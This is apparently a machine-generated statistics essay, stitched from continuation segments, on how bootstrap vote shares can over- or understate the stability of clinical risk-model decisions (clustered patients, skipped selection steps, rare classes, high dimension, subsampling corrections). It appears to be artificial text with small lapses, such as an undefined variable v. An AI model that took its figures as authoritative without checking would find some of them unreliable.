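Advocates of agreement scores can reply that they never claimed agreement shows an answer is correct. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure can be self-consistent and wrong. Riley and Collins ask developers to produce at least a model that is reliable in the population they sampled. The cases above are consistent with their view that instability is worth reporting because it is a problem in its own right and tends to produce inaccurate risk estimates in new patients.

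The reply justifies the measurement but not every use of it. For example, Cooper and colleagues' rule uses a vote share of about 0.85 to decide whom to classify. If the votes in the three-value example matched the table, the rule would withhold the correct decision for half the patients and return the wrong one for the 5% at greatest risk. The rule's benefit also varied widely between the learning procedures that Cooper and colleagues tested, so a developer who adopts it has to measure the benefit again for each procedure and population, using recorded outcomes.

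## When does the bootstrap itself misjudge how much decisions vary?

A vote share can be a poor measure of stability as well as of accuracy. The bootstrap imitates a new training set well only if the rows of the old one are independent draws from the population, each resampled model goes through the whole learning procedure, and repeated rows affect that procedure much as new ones would. When a condition fails, agreement can be too high, as usually happens when each patient contributes several rows, or too low, as can happen when a regression has many predictors for its sample size.

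### Rows that belong together

Suppose a training set's 1,000 rows are the records of 100 patients, each copied ten times. A logistic regression gives the same estimates on the copies as on the 100 originals, so its true standard error is that of a model trained on 100 patients. A bootstrap that draws individual rows treats them as 1,000 different patients, so the standard deviation of the resampled estimates is too small by a factor of √10. In the smooth case, a patient whose estimate is one true standard error above the threshold should get a vote share of Φ(1), or 0.84, but this bootstrap gives Φ(3.16), or 0.999.

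Real data are rarely this extreme. If each patient contributes m rows with the same predictors, and the errors of any two of those rows have a correlation of ρ, the true variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent rows. With ten rows per patient and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the share of models that agree comes out as 0.95 when it should be 0.84.

Out-of-bag scoring, which tests each model only on rows missing from its bootstrap sample, doesn't help when a patient's row appears ten times in the data. A bootstrap sample omits a given row 37% of the time, but it omits all ten less than once in 20,000 times, so an omitted row nearly always has a copy in the training data.

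The remedy is to draw whole patients and take all their rows. This is unnecessary in *Wallisch*-style simulations of independent patients, but it is needed for brain scans. *Brain classification reveals the right cerebellum as the best biomarker of dyslexia* draws subjects with replacement and uses the same draw for every voxel (a small cube of the scan), because subjects, unlike voxels, are independent of one another. For records that depend on when staff made them, one can draw blocks of consecutive weeks. The blocks have to be long enough that neighbouring ones are nearly independent, but longer blocks leave fewer to draw from.

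The right unit to resample also depends on how the study would be repeated. If a repeat would recruit new patients at the same five hospitals, the bootstrap should draw patients within each hospital. If it would recruit at five other hospitals, the bootstrap should draw hospitals, but five are too few for a reliable answer. They allow only 126 different combinations, about a third of the resamples omit any given hospital, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance between hospitals by a fifth on average. A single graph is the extreme case of too few units, which is why Meneghini and colleagues redrew its links.

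### Steps left outside the loop

Suppose the hospital keeps diabetes in its model because the coefficient is 2.2 standard errors from zero, above a cut-off of 1.96, and the model classifies one patient as high risk only if it includes diabetes. If the developers select the predictors once and refit only the coefficients, every resampled model includes diabetes and the patient's vote share is close to 1. If they repeat the selection in each resample, diabetes passes the cut-off in about Φ(2.2 − 1.96) ≈ 0.59 of the resamples, and the vote share falls to about the same value.

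The wider intervals that Altman and Andersen found are consistent with the same conclusion, but they don't isolate the effect of skipping the selection, because neither set of intervals they compared came from a bootstrap that skipped it.

Tuning also adds variation. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* simulated 500 datasets at each sample size and estimated the penalty's strength in each. For all three penalised regressions, the estimates varied more in smaller samples. A bootstrap that keeps the original penalty in every resample misses this variation, and it misses the most in small samples. Recalibration, which corrects a model's risk estimates on separate data, adds variation as well. Riley and Collins give a random forest example, but it doesn't show how much of this variation a bootstrap would miss by recalibrating only once, because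 they attribute the extra instability mainly to growing the forest with 300 fewer patients, who were set aside for recalibration.

Fixing a threshold that the developers chose from the data can make the bootstrap understate or overstate how much decisions vary. Suppose the threshold has a standard error of 0.025, the same as the example patient's estimate. If the threshold and the estimate vary independently, their difference has a standard error of 0.035, and the patient's vote share is 0.71 instead of the 0.79 obtained with a fixed threshold. But if the hospital always flags the fifth of patients with the highest estimates, a sample with unusually many deaths raises both the estimate and the threshold. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.016, and the vote share is 0.90.

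Repeating every step can also cause a problem, because bootstrap samples contain copies of rows. In ten-fold cross-validation, about 59% of the held-out rows of a bootstrap sample have a copy among the rows used for fitting. (The number of other copies of a row roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and each copy lands in another fold with probability 0.9.) Models that memorise their training data therefore score too well, so the chosen penalty tends to be too weak and the resampled models too variable. *Identifying Prognostic SNPs in Clinical Cohorts* uses subsamples without replacement to avoid the bias that copies introduce in methods with a tuning parameter.

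*Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* describes the same difficulty with cross-fitting, which fits a model on some folds and applies it to the others. According to the paper, the ordinary bootstrap is probably not consistent there, so the bootstrap distribution may not approach the true one even with unlimited data. Keeping all copies of a patient in the same fold at least prevents a model from being applied to patients it was fitted on.

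### Selecting noise too often

The bootstrap can also exaggerate how much the selected predictors vary. In *Selection of variables for multivariable models*, Wallisch, Dunkler and colleagues (2020) simulated data with 17 candidate variables, eight of which affected the outcome. Their procedure repeatedly dropped the least significant variable until all p-values were below 0.157. They drew 1,000 datasets at each sample size, counted how often the procedure selected exactly those eight variables, and compared this with the average estimate from resampling a single dataset.

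| Examples | True frequency | Bootstrap estimate | Subsamples of 50% | Subsamples of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| 750 | 18.8% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 16.8% |

Most of the bootstrap's error arises because estimates from bootstrap samples have twice the variance around the truth that estimates from fresh datasets have. A noise variable passes the significance test in 15.7% of fresh datasets but in about 32% of bootstrap samples, because the standard deviation of its coefficient is √2 times the value used in the test. If the nine noise variables were independent, the chance of excluding them all would fall from 21% in fresh datasets to 3% in bootstrap samples. A subsample drawn without replacement is itself a smaller sample from the population, so noise variables pass the test at the right rate.

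The 80% subsamples were nearly right on average but unreliable for any one dataset. With 750 examples, their typical error was 20.7 percentage points, which was larger than the frequency they were estimating. The typical error was 16.3 points for the bootstrap and 12.1 for half-samples.

These figures describe which variables the models select, not how the models vote. If different noise variables move a patient's estimate across the threshold, the bootstrap will understate agreement. But as Riley and Collins point out, models with different predictors can give similar estimates when the predictors are highly correlated. In that case, the bootstrap's error in variable selection hardly affects the vote.

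### Small samples and rare classes

In a very small dataset, one unusual patient can have too much influence. Riley and Collins warn that a bootstrap sample may contain an outlier more than once. In a bootstrap sample of 30 patients, three copies of the same outlier make up a tenth of the data.

A bootstrap sample can also miss a rare class entirely. If the training set has three deaths, about 5% of bootstrap samples contain none, and a logistic regression can't estimate the risk of death from those samples. Drawing deaths and survivors separately prevents this, but it fixes the number of deaths, which would vary if the study were repeated with new patients. In a sample of 300 patients with 21 deaths, that number has a standard deviation of about 4.4, and a change of that size shifts the average estimated risk by about a fifth.

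Discarding the failed resamples is risky because they may be the ones that would have disagreed. *When emotional intelligence measures disagree*, a study that sorted students into four profiles, kept 1,471 of its 2,000 resamples. It rejected the rest because a profile had too few members or did not match the original closely enough. If a classifier lost as many resamples and 90% of the remaining models chose one class, the share among all 2,000 could be from 66% to 93%, depending on how the discarded models would have voted.

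Small groups can distort the bootstrap even when both classes are present. Suppose fresh samples contain an average of two deaths among diabetic patients. About 14% of fresh samples would contain none, compared with about 28% of bootstrap samples, averaged over possible training sets. Without any such deaths, an unpenalised logistic regression has no finite coefficient for diabetes, and its risk estimate for these patients falls to nearly zero. This is a form of separation, in which a predictor perfectly identifies the outcome for some or all patients. A penalty keeps the coefficients finite. Arsov and colleagues show that the stability of logistic regression depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the fitted coefficients. Separation pushes that eigenvalue towards zero.

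The opposite error occurs if the original sample contains no deaths in the group. Suppose ten patients have a rare condition with a true risk of 0.20, and the model estimates their risk by their own death rate. All ten survive in about 11% of samples. Resampling such a sample can't produce a death in the group, so every resampled model estimates a risk of zero and classifies these patients as low risk, although 62% of models trained on fresh groups of ten would put the risk at or above 0.20.

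### Many predictors

El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied linear regressions in which the number of predictors, p, is a substantial fraction of the number of examples, n. They found that resampling whole rows, as in the procedure described here, overstates the variance of the estimates. The residual bootstrap, which keeps the predictors fixed and resamples the prediction errors, understates the variance. Its 95% intervals missed the true coefficient 10% to 15% of the time when p/n was 0.3 and about 20% when it was 0.5.

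For ordinary least squares with normally distributed predictors, they derived the size of the error. Let κ = p/n, and let w be the number of copies of an example, treated as a Poisson variable with mean 1. First find the c for which the average of 1/(1 + cw) is 1 − κ. If A is the average of 1/(1 + cw)², the bootstrap variance divided by the true variance is approximately

[κ/(1 − κ − A) − 1/(1 − κ)] / [κ/(1 − κ)].

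The result holds for any fixed combination of coefficients, which includes the score of a new patient. The last column translates it into votes.

| Predictors per example | Bootstrap variance relative to true variance | Vote share that should be 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.83 |

In their simulations with a ratio of predictors to examples of 0.3, the variance was also about 1.3 times too large for least squares, but about twice too large for two regression methods designed to resist outliers. Above a ratio of 0.63, a bootstrap sample usually has fewer distinct examples than predictors, so least squares no longer has a unique solution.

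Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, extended the analysis to penalised linear and logistic regression. With a very weak penalty and more examples than predictors, their linear regression results agreed with the earlier ones. (A sentence in their review of earlier work reverses El Karoui and Purdom's finding, but their results section states it correctly.) With more predictors than examples, both kinds of bootstrap understated the variance, which would make agreement too high. The best penalty reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, and logistic regression behaved similarly.

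The ordinary bootstrap does well when data are plentiful. For penalised linear regression, Clarté and colleagues show that the error in its variance estimate eventually falls as the inverse cube of the number of examples per predictor, faster than for the alternatives they studied. Their theory assumes normally distributed predictors and a correctly specified model, and it doesn't cover neural networks. It is still a reason for caution about cases like the BACE networks, which had more features than training molecules.

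### Procedures that jump

For some procedures, more data does not make the bootstrap accurate. *Asymptotics of the Empirical Bootstrap Method Beyond Asymptotic Normality* (2020) proves that the bootstrap is inconsistent for estimators that are sensitive to small uniform perturbations of the data. The paper offers alternative intervals with guaranteed minimum coverage, though some may be wider than necessary.

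The bootstrap also misjudges the variability of estimators that converge at the rate n^(−1/3), such as the position of a split in a decision tree. *Misclassification of current status data* discusses a medical example, in which researchers know only whether an event had happened by the time of a single examination. The ordinary bootstrap gives inconsistent intervals for the estimated probability of the event. Inconsistency alone doesn't determine the direction of the error, so one can't correct a tree's vote share by simply moving it up or down.

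Laber and Murphy, in *A Prediction Interval for the Misclassification Rate*, considered the related problem of putting an interval around the error rate of one trained classifier. Amstat News (2011) explains that the difficulty is a lack of smoothness, because even if the classifier changes smoothly with the data, each prediction is either right or wrong. Wei and Nobel (2011), in *Discussion of "Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification"*, state that for linear classifiers the usual bootstrap interval is consistent if the probability that an input lies exactly on the best linear boundary is zero, but may be inconsistent if that probability is positive.

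Even where the interval is consistent, it can be too narrow in small samples. Wei and Nobel tested intervals meant to contain the true error rate 95% of the time. On four datasets with few features, the intervals contained it 80% to 87% of the time with 30 training examples and 87% to 91% with 100. On three datasets with 50 to 60 features, the upper limit exceeded the true error rate only 2% to 8% of the time with 30 examples. Classifiers with so many features usually fit 30 examples perfectly, so resampling those examples reveals little about errors on new ones.

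A cluster of inputs on the boundary also makes the bootstrap underestimate average churn, because its errors do not cancel as they do when patients are spread evenly around the threshold. Suppose 10% of patients have identical records that place them exactly on the boundary, and all others are far from it. On average, two models trained on fresh data disagree on 5% of patients, while two resampled models disagree on about 3.3%. The gap remains however large the training set is, because v is still uniform on the boundary.

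### Smaller resamples

According to Clarté and colleagues, a bootstrap sample has the right size but the wrong distribution because it repeats examples, while a subsample drawn without replacement has the right distribution but is too small. Subsample size affects the vote because models trained on fewer examples vary more, but large subsamples of the same data overlap, which makes their models more alike. In the smooth case, estimates from subsamples containing a fraction r of the examples have a standard deviation of s√(1/r − 1) around the original estimate.

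| Fraction drawn | Spread relative to s | Vote share for an estimate one standard error above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 0.632 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.999 |

Half-samples give about the same vote share as the bootstrap, which Wallisch and colleagues also show for models with fixed predictors. Larger subsamples make the same decision look much more stable, so a vote share from subsampling is hard to interpret unless the developers report the fraction of the data in each subsample.

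Analysts who have stored the estimated risks can correct the spread before counting votes. They multiply each resampled estimate's difference from the original estimate by √(r/(1 − r)), preferably on the log-odds scale, and count how many adjusted estimates are above the threshold. For the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m examples with replacement, the multiplier is √(m/n).

The m-out-of-n bootstrap can be consistent where the ordinary one fails, provided that m grows with n while m/n shrinks to zero. The multiplier that rescales the spread from size m to size n must match the procedure's rate of convergence. For an estimator with the rate n^(−1/3), it is the cube root of m/n instead of the square root. *Misclassification of current status data* notes that the conditions on m give little guidance for choosing it in a real sample. Bickel and Sakov's method tries successively smaller values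 of m and chooses one where the rescaled results change least from one value to the next.

Without the correction, the variation among models trained on small subsamples reflects how much a model trained on less data would vary. With r = 0.1, the subsamples overlap little, and in the smooth case the models' estimates vary about 95% as much as those of models trained on separate datasets of that size. The hospital can use this to estimate how stable its decisions would be with 50 patients, but not to measure directly how stable they are with 500.

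### Testing the score

Developers can test a score by simulation, as Wallisch and colleagues did for variable selection. They draw many training sets from an artificial population that resembles their data, fit one model per set to find π, and compare π with the v_B they get by resampling each set. With 1,000 training sets and 1,000 resamples of each, this takes a million model fits for each sample size. Riley and Collins say they would welcome such research on prediction instability.

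An artificial population may lack whatever makes the real data difficult. Wei and Nobel partly avoided this problem by treating a whole dataset, such as 4,601 emails, as the population and drawing training sets of 30 or 100 from it. The training sets must be small relative to the dataset, or they will overlap too much.

With a large dataset, one can also train models on separate parts and count how often their decisions differ. Suppose a group of hospitals has one record for each of 21,000 patients and sets 1,000 aside for testing. Pairs of models trained on resamples of the other 20,000 disagree on 2.0% of the test patients. The group then divides the 20,000 into ten parts of 2,000, trains an original model on each part, and trains further models on resamples of that part.

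| Training set | Churn predicted by resampling | Churn observed between separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 patients | 2.0% | – |
| One part of 2,000 | 6.1% | 9.0% |

The observed churn of 9.0% should be compared with the 6.1% predicted within the parts, because both are for training sets of 2,000. The 2.0% prediction is for the full training set, and models trained on a tenth of the data vary more. In the smooth case, churn should rise by a factor of √10, from 2.0% to 6.3%, which is close to 6.1%. If the average disagreement of one model with the others has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the observed figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 6.1% and 9.0%. The observed churn is about 1.5 times the predicted churn, and if the same ratio held for the full training set, its churn would be about 3.0% instead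 of 2.0%.

Whether the ratio holds depends on what causes the error. Dependence between patients treated at the same hospital could produce a similar error at both sizes, while an error caused by having many predictors would shrink as the training set grew. The developers also have to divide the data by the unit they believe is independent. If each patient had ten rows and the developers divided the rows at random, most patients would appear in several parts. The models would then agree too much, and the test would not detect the bootstrap's error.

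The comparison should use churn on both sides, because in the smooth case the average instability index would be too low even if the bootstrap worked perfectly.

The developers can use the same models to test individual scores. They take the test patients whose vote share in one part is between 0.90 and 0.95, and count how many get the opposite class from the original model of another part. In the smooth case, about 12% to 18% of these patients should get the opposite class. If 30% do, vote shares in that range overstate how stable the decisions are, even if average churn looks right.
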